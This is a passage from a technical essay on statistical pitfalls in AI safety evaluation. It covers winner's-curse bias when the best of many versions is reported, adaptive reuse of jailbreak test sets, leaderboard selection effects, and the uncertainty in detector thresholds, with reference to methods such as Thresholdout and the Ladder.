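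$$z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,G + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

The shared part of the error moves all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which version wins. Only the private parts produce the winner's curse, so the bias is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.8 the factor is 0.45, which reduces the bias from 2.8 points to about 1.25. The true rate then falls inside the interval about 89% of the time and below the upper bound about 81% of the time.

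At a correlation of 0.8, a prompt that succeeds against one version also succeeds against any given other version 82% of the time, compared with 10% if their failures were unrelated. Twenty light rewordings of one system prompt might well be that strongly correlated, but a system prompt, an input filter and a fine-tuned model might not.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the winning version's score can be too optimistic, both in simulations and in experiments that tuned prompts on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They propose a correction called SIREN, and found that allowing for the selection could change whether a tuned system was judged better than the default one.

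### When one version is truly better

When one version is much better than the rest, the choice hardly depends on luck. For example, a version with a true rate of 3% would almost always win against nineteen with true rates of 10%, and its interval would be about as reliable as if the team had never tested the others.

A moderate lead is the harder case. Suppose the best version has a true rate of 6% and the other nineteen have 10%, with independent errors. The best version gets the lowest score about four times in five. In the remaining fifth, one of the 10% versions scores lowest, at about 6.7% on average, and its interval of roughly 4% to 9% excludes its true rate of 10%.

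Neufeld and colleagues simulated how often a 90% interval for the winning candidate covers its true value. Coverage was 0.85% when the candidates did not differ, 77.9% when the differences were medium, and 88.8% when they were strong. In another simulation, one candidate was better than all the others by four standard errors. Overall coverage was 85.2%, but it was 93.6% in the datasets where the best candidate won and zero where another candidate won. Another candidate can overcome so large an advantage only with a score so far above its own true value that its interval is unlikely to include that value.

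Neufeld and colleagues conclude that someone who picks the wrong candidate is wrong about both which candidate is best and how good the chosen one is. They therefore want an interval to be valid for the particular candidate that won, not just on average over all possible winners, though they acknowledge that statisticians disagree about this. The stricter requirement seems appropriate for a safety team, because it deploys one version and users face that version's risks.

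*Valuing Winners* (2026) also distinguishes the error in the chosen option's estimated value from regret, the loss from not having chosen the best option. In the example with one 6% version, the team's regret averages about 0.7 points, and the team understates the chosen version's attack success rate by about 0.8 points. With 20 equally good versions, the regret is zero, but the published score is still 2.8 points too low. Picking the version with the best score can therefore be a good way to choose what to deploy, even when that score overstates how safe it is.

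### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A reader can apply these formulas only if the developer discloses how many versions it tested, and developers often do not. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each system. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected samples of these contests from January to March 2025 and looked for unreleased models. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Providers did not have to publish the scores of private variants. (Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard, as they disclose.)

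Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores, so nobody outside Meta and the leaderboard's operators can say how much luck contributed to Meta's published result. To measure the effect of luck, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. In a second trial, two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, but that gap may include a real difference in quality.

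Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but ordinary noise is enough to produce the winner's curse. A margin of 21 points corresponds to a standard error of about 11. If 27 equally good variants had independent errors of that size, the best would score about 20 points too high on average.

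The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also simulated it, but they give the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that their simulated variants differed in true quality. The note argues that finding a truly better variant is a legitimate use of a test, and that only the gain from luck is a bias. This objection is sound, so the 50 and 100 points can't be used as estimates of bias. In Arena's own simulation of identical variants, the best of 50 was about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. That result and the 20 points calculated above are consistent with the same theory. The best of 50 is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 instead of 11, presumably because more votes went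 into each score.

Arena also points out that its scores continue to change after release. Visitors keep voting, and the new votes played no part in choosing the variant. Its policy, last updated in April 2026, allows providers to test several variants before release, and Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough fresh votes. The fresh votes remove the bias completely only if Arena leaves the old ones out of the score. If a provider chose the variant using 3,000 votes and Arena adds 2,000 fresh ones, roughly 60% of the bias remains. A fixed set of 400 jailbreak prompts gets no new data, so a bias in its published score stays until somebody writes new prompts.

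### How many hidden versions a claim can withstand

An outsider does not know how many variants a provider tested. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many the provider could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing.

They start from the lead of a provider's submitted model over a fixed rival, divided by its standard error. Call this $z$. For a single model and a 5% error rate, the lead is convincing if $z$ exceeds 1.645. Now suppose the submitted model is the best of $k$ variants, none of them truly better than the rival. The chance of a lead at least as large as $z$ is greatest when all the variants are exactly as good as the rival, and it then equals

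$$P_k(z) = E_H\!\left[\,1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z-\sqrt{r}\,H}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{k}\,\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, $r$ is the correlation between the variants' leads, and $H$ is the error they share. When $H$ is fixed, the remaining errors are independent, so the $k$th power is the probability that no variant reaches $z$. The formula subtracts this probability from one and averages over $H$. If $r$ is zero, it reduces to $1-\Phi(z)^k$, which at $z = 1.645$ is $1-0.95^k$, the failure rate of the upper bound in the 20-version case.

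The sensitivity curve shows, for each assumed correlation between the variants' scores, the largest $k$ for which this chance stays at or below 5%. In Yang and Chen's example, the curve has a value of 17 at a correlation of 0.56, so the claim holds up if the provider tested at most 17 variants and every pair of them had a correlation of at least 0.56. It would not hold up for 27 variants. The curve does not estimate how many variants the provider actually tested.

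The required $z$ depends heavily on the assumed correlation between variants. In one of their examples with 27 variants, $z$ must reach 2.68 if the correlation is 0.56, but only 2.31 if it is 0.86. These are the thresholds for about 14 and 5 independent variants. The correlation must be the minimum over all pairs, not the average. If a provider tested 26 near-copies and one quite different model, the average would be high even though the different model had a separate chance of a lucky score.

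An outsider who doesn't know how many versions a team tested can apply the same reasoning to a safety score, comparing it with a fixed limit instead of the rival. The original result of 40 successes in 400 prompts supports the claim "below 15%" even if it was the lowest score among about 20 versions with independent errors, but it supports "below 13%" only if the team tested a single version.

The relevant correlation is between the versions' overall scores, and it can be much lower than the correlation between their answers to individual questions. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 mathematics problems. Across all the questions together, the variants' answers had a correlation of about 0.90, but their combined scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The combined score was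 the plain average of the two benchmark results. GSM8K, which is smaller and therefore noisier, accounted for 91% of the variance in that average, and the variants agreed much less on it than on MMLU.

In the 20-version case, the bias would be 0.9 points at a correlation of 0.90 and 2.1 points at 0.46. A safety benchmark that averages several attack categories with equal weight could have the same problem if the versions differ most on its smallest category.

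The correlation also depends on the population the claim is about. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects, and redrew whole subjects instead of single questions, the correlation of the combined scores rose from 0.46 to 0.92. Variants of one model tend to be strong and weak in the same subjects, so a change of subjects raises or lowers their scores together.

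### The audit of 394 leaderboard claims

Yang and Chen applied their method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by average accuracy on six benchmarks. They examined 394 claims that a model was better than the next-ranked model from another provider. For 391 of them, the lead was not statistically convincing, even assuming the provider had tested only one model. The median $z$ was 0.17, about a tenth of the value needed for a convincing lead.

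Selection could therefore matter for only three claims. Yang and Chen assumed 27 hidden variants, a number taken from Singh and colleagues, and a minimum correlation of 0.56. Under these assumptions, two of the three claims were no longer supported. The method did not cover the third because the two models were too similar, but a cruder correction that does not use the correlation still supported it. The claim of the top-ranked model had a $z$ of 2.61. At a correlation of 0.56, it remained supported with up to 17 hidden variants, or only 8 once Yang and Chen allowed for the uncertainty in their estimates. One claim on the second version of the leaderboard, with a $z$ of 3.01, remained supported after every adjustment in their main analysis.

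On this leaderboard, ordinary sampling error undermines far more claims than hidden selection does, but that result depends on the kind of claim. In a ranking of 395 models, neighbours are bound to have similar scores, and few of their differences could be significant on any test of this size. A claim that a safeguard reduces the attack success rate from 40% to 10% has a much larger margin. A claim that the rate is under some limit may have a margin of any size, and nobody has audited published safety scores in a similar way.

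Assuming 27 variants is reasonable. The leaderboard's public records list 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organisations. About 68% submitted at least two models, and 3.2% submitted at least 27. These counts cover public submissions over the leaderboard's life, so they do not show how many variants competed for any one place, and they exclude any variants the organisations tested privately.

### What the replayed selections leave open

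Yang and Chen also tested how much selection reduces coverage in practice. They took twelve families of three to eight related models whose answers are all public. For each family, they repeatedly drew new samples of the questions, selected the highest-scoring model, and computed a bound that should hold 99.5% of the time. Across families, it held in 99.32% to 99.5% of the samples, with a median of 99.45%. Coverage was below the nominal level in seven families, but no shortfall was large enough to rule out chance.

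This bound was an upper limit on the correlation between the winner's score and the rival's, which Yang and Chen need as an input to their method. The winner was the sibling with the highest score, and a high score is only indirectly connected with an error in the estimated correlation. Selection could therefore leave the bound almost unchanged while doing much more damage to an interval for the winner's score, which matters to anyone who reports the best of a few versions.

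Yang and Chen found an average correlation of about 0.71 in a typical family among the twelve they studied. At that correlation, the formulas imply that if all the siblings are equally good, the nominal 95% interval for the winner's score should cover the true value about 94% of the time in a family of three and about 90% in a family of eight. Coverage will be closer to 95% when one sibling is clearly better. For small families of similar models, the true loss of coverage is probably a few percentage points.

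The replays can't show what happens in larger searches. At the same correlation of 0.71, the formula gives a coverage of about 84% for 27 equally good versions and 76% for 100. This is much better than the 8% for 100 independent versions, but the intervals still miss the true rate about three to five times as often as the stated 5%. An automated prompt optimiser can easily generate a hundred candidates, and it usually uses the scores of earlier candidates to build new ones. Neither the formula nor Yang and Chen's method allows for this.

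The correlation is the largest unknown for safety scores. Yang and Chen's families all consist of models that answer questions on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. We don't know whether 20 system prompts fail on the same jailbreaks as consistently as 20 fine-tuned models fail on the same mathematics problems. A team that has stored the result of every version on every prompt can calculate the correlation. On Chatbot Arena, where each variant faces different voters with different prompts, Yang and Chen found correlations close to zero, so shared errors hardly reduce the bias from reporting the best variant there.

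Safety scores also differ because the best ones are close to zero, where the normal approximation is inaccurate. Suppose that 20 versions each have a true attack success rate of 1%. Each version has a 1.8% chance of showing no successful attacks on 400 prompts. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 30%, and with 100 versions it is 84%. The team would then report no successes in 400 attempts, with an exact 95% interval from 0% to 0.92%, which excludes the true rate of 1%.

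## Using one evaluation set many times

The formulas for the best of 20 versions assume that the safety team wrote all 20 before it saw any scores on the 400 evaluation prompts. More often, a team tests one version, looks at the result, changes the system prompt and tests again on the same prompts. This is adaptive reuse, in which earlier results on the evaluation data shape the next system tested. It can bias a score far more than choosing from a fixed list does, because the team learns something about those particular prompts from each result and can use everything it has learned so far in the next version.

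### A high score from random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how much a series of scores can reveal. Suppose a benchmark for detectors contains $n$ messages with hidden labels, harmful or harmless, and anyone may submit a detector and see its accuracy. An attacker builds detectors that decide by coin flip, with the flip tied to the text so that the same message always gets the same verdict. On new messages, every such detector is right half the time. The attacker then does the following:

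1. Submit $k$ of these detectors and note their scores.
2. Reverse all the verdicts of any detector that scored below half.
3. Combine the $k$ detectors by majority vote and submit the result.

By luck, each detector's accuracy on the benchmark differs a little from 50%, on average by $1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$. Reversing the unlucky ones turns all these differences into advantages. With 1,000 messages, the average detector is now right on 51.3% of the benchmark. For any one message, the number of correct votes therefore has a mean of $k/2 + k/\sqrt{2\pi n}$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}/2$. The majority is right when the correct votes exceed $k/2$, so the expected score is

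$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k/\sqrt{2\pi n}}{\sqrt{k}/2}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 500$ this is 71%, and the usual 95% interval runs from 69% to 74%. The true accuracy is still 50%, since a majority vote among coin flips is another coin flip on any message outside the benchmark. (Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring detectors instead of reversing them, which gives about 65.5%.)

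| Random detectors submitted | Best single score | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53% | 54% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 500 | 55% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 55% | 87% |

The middle column shows the winner's curse for a fixed list of detectors, which hardly grows after the first hundred. The attacker in the right-hand column makes only one more submission. The first $k$ detectors do not depend on any score, so this single adaptive step causes the whole difference between the two columns.

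### Logarithmic and square-root growth

The two columns follow different laws, which a short counting argument explains. For one fixed system, the probability that its score on $n$ items misses the truth by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. For a fixed list of $k$ systems, the probability that at least one score misses by that much is at most $k$ times larger. To keep it small, $\varepsilon$ has to be roughly

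$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}$$

An adaptive analyst can end up with many more than $k$ systems. If each answer is one bit, such as "above half" or "below half", then $k$ answers can lead to $2^k$ different final systems, and the bound has to cover all of them. Replacing $k$ by $2^k$ changes the logarithm to $k \ln 2$, and the error becomes roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2}{2n}} \approx 0.59\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

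This is only an upper limit, but when $k$ is small compared with $n$, the majority vote's excess score is about $0.32\sqrt{k/n}$, more than half the limit.

According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), an evaluator who answers questions with plain averages needs a sample that grows with the logarithm of the number of questions if they are fixed in advance, but in proportion to that number if they are adaptive, meaning that each can depend on earlier answers. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 doubles the required sample in the first case and multiplies it by 100 in the second.

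### The researcher who only reads the failures

In a more ordinary case than submitting random detectors, a researcher on the safety team reads the 40 successful attacks among the 400 prompts. She notices that several use the same trick, such as presenting the request as fiction, and adds a general sentence against it to the system prompt. Because she didn't train on the attacks or copy them into the system prompt, she could reasonably say that no evaluation data entered the system.

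Her sentence still depends on which prompts were in the sample, so the next score on those prompts is not a held-out score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists "analyst-in-the-loop decisions" among the ways of reusing a holdout, alongside tuning settings and deciding when to stop training. Reading failures also reveals much more than a score does. A score on 400 prompts carries at most 9 bits of information, while a list of which 40 prompts succeeded carries about 180, even if she reads none of them.

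Suppose ten tricks each account for successful attacks on 1% of the prompts from this source, for a true attack success rate of 10%. Each trick would succeed on 4 of the 400 prompts on average, but the most common one in the sample will, by chance, succeed on about 7. If her new sentence blocks that trick completely, the attack success rate falls from 10% to about 8.2% on the 400 prompts, but only to 9% on new prompts. The measured gain is nearly twice the true gain.

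If she blocks the five tricks that were most common in this sample, the score falls to about 3.2%, but the true rate is 5%. The usual interval, 1.5% to 4.9%, just misses the true rate. The bias comes from choosing tricks that happened to be frequent in the sample, so if she blocked all ten, there would be no bias, and the score and the true rate would both be zero.

### Thresholdout

In the same paper, Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst consult a holdout many times. The analyst may do anything with the tuning data but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm. A question is any quantity averaged over items, such as the share of prompts to which a given chatbot answers harmfully. For each question, Thresholdout does the following:

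1. Compute the average on the tuning data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, give or take some random noise, return the tuning average.
3. Otherwise return the holdout average with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget is spent, stop answering.

When the two averages agree, the analyst learns little about the holdout beyond that. When they disagree, the noise hides the contribution of any single item. Computer scientists call this property differential privacy and first developed it to protect individuals in databases. Dwork and colleagues prove that an analyst whose questions depend on the holdout only through such answers can hardly overfit to it. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than the square of that size.

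They demonstrated the problem and the remedy on synthetic data. The training set and the holdout each contained 10,000 items with 10,000 random variables, and a coin flip decided each item's label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in each. About 5% of the variables, or 500 out of 10,000, pass this check by chance. The analyst then let 500 selected variables vote on the label. The resulting classifier was over 63% accurate on both the training set and the holdout, but 50% accurate on fresh data.

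With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy, although a threshold of 0.04 allows an error of up to 4 percentage points. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

The settings in these experiments were looser than the proof requires, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge. De Stefani and Upfal (2019), in *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level*, point out that at this sample size the guarantee is empty, because the proven limit on the probability of error is no smaller than 1. They also calculated what a real guarantee would cost. To answer ten questions to within 5 points with 90% confidence, when only one of the ten triggers a disagreement, the theorem requires a holdout of about 3.7 million items. (They print the margin as 0.5, but their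 arithmetic uses 0.05.)

A simple alternative is to collect a fresh evaluation set for every question. By Hoeffding's inequality, ten sets of about 1,060 items each, or 10,600 items in total, would provide the same guarantee. Thresholdout requires less data than this approach only after about 3,000 questions. Its theorem describes the worst case, and the algorithm probably works with much less data, but an evaluator who wants a proven interval can't rely on that. A safety team with 400 prompts has far too few for the proof to help.

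### Revealing only improvements

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder algorithm, is simpler and adds no noise. It stores the best score so far and compares each new version with it. If the new version beats that score by more than a set step, the algorithm releases the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score. With a step of 1 point and a best attack success rate of 10%, the algorithm reports 10% for a version that scores 9.3%, and 9% for a version that scores 8.6%.

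A rate between 0% and 100% can fall by a whole point at most 100 times, so nearly all the answers are repeats that reveal very little. This leaves few enough possible sequences of answers for the counting argument to give a small bound. Blum and Hardt show that the error grows at most as $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{k/n}$, but the analyst gets no estimate for a version that doesn't improve on the previous best by a full point.

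They tested a variant that sets its own step, at about one standard error of the difference between two versions. Under the random-guess attack with 4,000 labels, scores were strongly inflated on an ordinary leaderboard but only slightly on the Ladder. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, which hosts contests to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The Ladder's ranking was very close to the official one, so using the Ladder did little harm in a competition with little overfitting to prevent.

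The Ladder's guarantee also requires a large evaluation set. Even with the best step size, Blum and Hardt's theorem requires nearly 300,000 items to keep the error within 5 points over 100 submissions with 95% confidence. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that lets the leaderboard overfit severely when the sample is small, as it usually is in safety testing. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the required sample grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls.

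A team that needs only a decision can reveal even less about the holdout. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes reporting only "pass" or "fail" for each version and stopping after one pass or a small number of passes. If the analyst stops at the first pass, every earlier result was "fail". The analyst could therefore have written the whole sequence of versions in advance by assuming that each one would fail, so the logarithmic law for fixed lists applies again.

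Suppose the safety team may release its chatbot when at most 20 of the 400 attacks succeed. A version with a true attack success rate of 10% has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, so even testing 50 such versions has less than a 5% chance of producing a false pass. This bound holds only if nobody on the team sees the scores or reads the failures. The procedure also leaves the team without an unbiased score to publish, and Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small holdout for that.

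### Rebuilt image tests and Kaggle competitions

The best evidence from practice is much more reassuring than these theories, which describe what an analyst could do to a test set. For years, researchers had compared models on two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a broad range of existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet.

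The models with the best scores on the old test lost the least on the new one, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If adaptive reuse had caused these drops, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Recht and colleagues conclude that adaptivity is an unlikely explanation and that the new images were slightly harder, a distribution shift. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) draws the practical lesson that the best strategy for doing well on the new test seems to have been to keep improving on the old one.

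A rebuilt test set can't fully separate overfitting from a change in the data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) avoids this problem by using Kaggle's records. Kaggle usually splits its test data at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition and their private scores only at the end. The difference between a submission's two scores therefore measures overfitting with almost no distribution shift.

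"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In nearly all those scored by accuracy, public and private scores agreed closely, and even among the top 10% of submissions the difference was typically less than 1 point. In one competition, participants made 24,532 submissions against 59,657 public test items, and the top public scores were about 1 point too high. On a yes-or-no task of that size, the majority-vote attack could have raised the public score by about 20 points with the same number of submissions.

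There were signs of a small effect. Gaps too large for chance to explain easily were more common among the top submissions than among submissions in general, and teams' first submissions came closest to what chance predicts. Adaptive reuse would produce this order. But with tens of thousands of test items, a significance test detects even tiny differences, and Roelofs and colleagues stress that their model of chance is highly idealised.

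Others have read Kaggle's history less favourably. In *Preserving Statistical Validity*, Dwork and colleagues wrote that the final scores often reveal significant overfitting, citing blog and forum posts. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics competition in which one team led the public ranking but finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows the competitions with the largest gaps between public and private scores and warns that participants can easily overfit to a public leaderboard.

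These accounts are compatible with the survey. Showing the largest gaps does not establish how common they are, and rankings can change a lot when scores differ by a fraction of a point. Roelofs and colleagues note that large changes in rank can occur without any adaptive overfitting. For a typical competition with a large test set, their estimate of less than 1 point is the best available.

### Does the reassurance extend to safety scores?

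All of these systems date from 2019 or earlier, apart from some in *Kaggle Chronicles*, and few of the test sets resemble a set of 400 jailbreak prompts. Size is the most obvious difference. Several of the Kaggle outliers had very small test sets, including one with 90 public items. In the formulas for adaptive reuse with plain averages, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so an excess of 0.1 points on 40,000 items would correspond to 1 point on 400.

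Whether the result carries over depends on why overfitting was so mild. Roelofs and colleagues cite three explanations proposed in work from the same period.

Competing models resemble each other, which limits the effect of luck, just as shared errors do in a fixed list of versions. In Blum and Hardt's photo-quality data, the best submissions failed on roughly the same items. The same is probably true of rewordings of one system prompt.

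Another reason is that questions on many benchmarks have more than two possible answers. The majority-vote attack works so well on yes-or-no questions because if one answer is wrong, the other must be right. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, ruling out one answer leaves 999 others. The accuracy of random guesses also varies less when there are more categories. Over 1,000 items, its standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points with two categories and 0.1 points with 1,000. Safety scores get little of this protection because most count a binary outcome, harmful or not.

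The last reason is that analysts submit ideas they have some independent reason to believe in, and tend to ignore small differences, rather than attacking the data. Blum and Hardt observe that an analyst who uses the holdout only to check whether a new version scores well above the previous best is in effect running the Ladder by hand. A program that searches for a higher score lacks this restraint unless somebody builds it in.

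### Programs that search against a score

Automated prompt optimisers and AI agents now do much of this tuning. A simple search proposes an edit, runs the new version on the validation data, and keeps the edit if the score improves by any amount. The effect on a small set can be large even if each version is almost identical to the one before.

Suppose that the chatbot fails on 40 of its 400 prompts and that no edit makes any real difference. Each edit only reshuffles the outcomes on 22 randomly chosen prompts, each of which then fails with a probability of 10%, so the true attack success rate stays at 10%. The program keeps an edit only if it reduces the total number of failures. At first, each attempt removes about 0.8 failures on average, but improvements become rarer as fewer failures remain. The measured rate falls to 5% after about 45 attempts and to 2.5% after about 110. If the program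 had instead made 45 separate edits to the original system prompt and kept only the best, the measured rate would have been about 8.9%.

The score can rise through luck even when successive versions are similar, because the program accumulates many small lucky gains. A program that also reads the failing prompts could target its edits at them and raise the score sooner. The assumption that no edit truly helps is pessimistic, because a real optimiser also finds real improvements. The published score includes both those improvements and the lucky gains.

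There are far fewer measurements on current systems than on Kaggle competitions. The SIREN experiments on MMLU-Pro found optimistic scores after automatic prompt tuning, but they cover only the last step of the search, choosing a winner. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in which AI systems solve abstract puzzles. By 2024 the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same private set of 100 tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting. That many scores would be enough to reconstruct the entire answer key if the labels were yes-or-no, but ARC answers are grids of coloured cells, which are far harder to reconstruct. The number of scores alone does not show how much overfitting occurred.

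There seems to be no survey of prompt optimisers or agents on the scale of the Kaggle study. A team can make the same comparison on its own system by using a second random split to score every version the optimiser keeps, and hiding those scores from the optimiser and from anyone who might adjust it. If the measured attack success rate falls from 10% to 5% on the first split but stays near 10% on the second, most of the apparent improvement comes from overfitting to the 400 prompts in the first split.

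## Thresholds and graders fitted on the evaluation data

A team that tests a single frozen system once can still leak evaluation data by fitting one number on it. That number might be the score at which a detector blocks a prompt, or the estimated error rate of a model that grades answers. The calibration split is meant to supply both numbers, but evaluators often take them from the evaluation split.

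### From a score to a decision

Suppose the safety team adds a filter that scores every incoming prompt, with higher scores for prompts that look more like attacks. The team wants to flag about 1% of harmless prompts. It runs the filter on 200 harmless prompts and sets the threshold at the third-highest score. The filter flags everything above the threshold, which is two of the 200 prompts, or 1%. The team then runs the filter on its 400 harmful prompts and reports the share above the threshold as the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

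If the 200 harmless prompts belong to the evaluation split, the 1% figure isn't an estimate of anything, because the team set the threshold to produce it. A filter that scored prompts at random would get the same result.

The 400 harmful prompts did not influence the threshold, so the usual interval for the detection rate is valid at that particular threshold. But the team's claim is about detection at a true false-positive rate of 1%, and the interval leaves out the uncertainty about which threshold gives that rate.

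The uncertainty from setting the threshold on a sample can be much larger than the confidence interval. Suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful prompts follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are three standard deviations apart. At a true false-positive rate of 1%, the filter detects 75% of attacks. If researchers set the threshold using 200 harmless prompts, the true detection rate has a 95% range of about 60% to 88%. The confidence interval from 400 attacks extends only about 4 points either side of the measured rate, so it contains 75% in about 37% of studies.

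### Reading both rates from one curve

Many papers on detectors report their results this way, including Liu's audit of injection detectors. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* for detectors that learn only from safe text. They plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate on the evaluation data, read off the detection rate at 5% false positives, and state that they did not calibrate the threshold separately.

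This practice is defended as a fair way to compare detectors. Detectors score inputs on different scales, and one that flags more inputs of every kind will catch more attacks. Setting each detector's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on the same harmless inputs removes that advantage.

The defence works if there are many harmless inputs. Chen and colleagues held out about 41,000 safe examples per model, enough to keep the true false-positive rate within roughly 0.2 points of 5% for data of the same kind. With 200 harmless prompts, the detection rates of two equally good filters could easily differ by 10 points only because of their thresholds. The errors in those thresholds need not cancel even when both filters are tested on the same prompts, because different prompts score highest on each filter.

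Even a fair comparison does not measure how a filter will perform in use. Operators must set a deployed filter's threshold before the prompts arrive, and they cannot adjust it afterwards so that it flags 1% of that week's harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues recognise the difference, since they analyse an independently calibrated threshold in an appendix and describe it as a possible deployment procedure, separate from their experiments.

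### How far the true rate can be from 1%

Even if the team uses a separate calibration split of 200 harmless prompts, drawn from the same source as the prompts the filter will face, the true false-positive rate will differ from 1%. The distribution of that rate is known exactly.

Take a harmless prompt at random and ask what share of all harmless prompts from the source score higher. If no two scores are equal, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The 200 calibration prompts therefore give 200 uniform random numbers, and the third-highest score corresponds to the third-smallest of them. That number follows a Beta(3, 198) distribution. In general, if $r$ of $n$ calibration prompts lie above the threshold, the true false-positive rate follows

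$$\mathrm{Beta}(r+1,\; n-r), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

When a threshold flags two of 200 calibration prompts, the true flag rate has a mean of about 1.5%, and the middle 95% of its distribution runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. The true rate is above the observed 1% in 68% of cases. This happens because the threshold is itself one of the calibration scores, so some new prompts will score between it and the lowest flagged calibration score, where no calibration prompt was counted.

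Chen and colleagues use a looser guarantee, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. It limits how far the share of calibration scores below any threshold can be from the true share. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true false-positive rate is at most

$$q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $q$ is the intended rate. For 200 prompts and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is 9.6 points, so the guarantee for a 1% threshold is a true rate of at most 10.6%.

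| Calibration prompts | Flagged | 95% range of the true rate | 95% upper bound from the Beta distribution | 95% upper bound from DKW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.3% to 3.6% | 3.1% | 10.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.6% to 1.8% | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Neither bound assumes a particular score distribution. DKW is looser because it covers every threshold at once, whereas the Beta calculation applies to one rank chosen in advance. To be 95% sure that a threshold set at 1% has a true rate of at most 1.5%, a team needs about 1,700 harmless prompts with the Beta calculation and about 74,000 with DKW.

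The extra width is useful if the team sees poor detection at 1% and decides to report the result at 2% instead. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) warns that guarantees for a rate fixed in advance no longer hold when the data influence the choice of rate. It builds its remedy on bands that, like DKW's, hold for all thresholds simultaneously.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes. In its example, the target error rate is 10%, and the true rate with 1,000 points is usually between 8% and 12%. With the same number of points and a target of 1%, the true rate could be almost double the target.

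### Conformal calibration

Split conformal prediction is a general method for setting such thresholds. It is usually used to put a range around a prediction so that the range contains the true outcome with, say, 90% probability. For a filter, it limits the probability that a new harmless prompt scores above the threshold.

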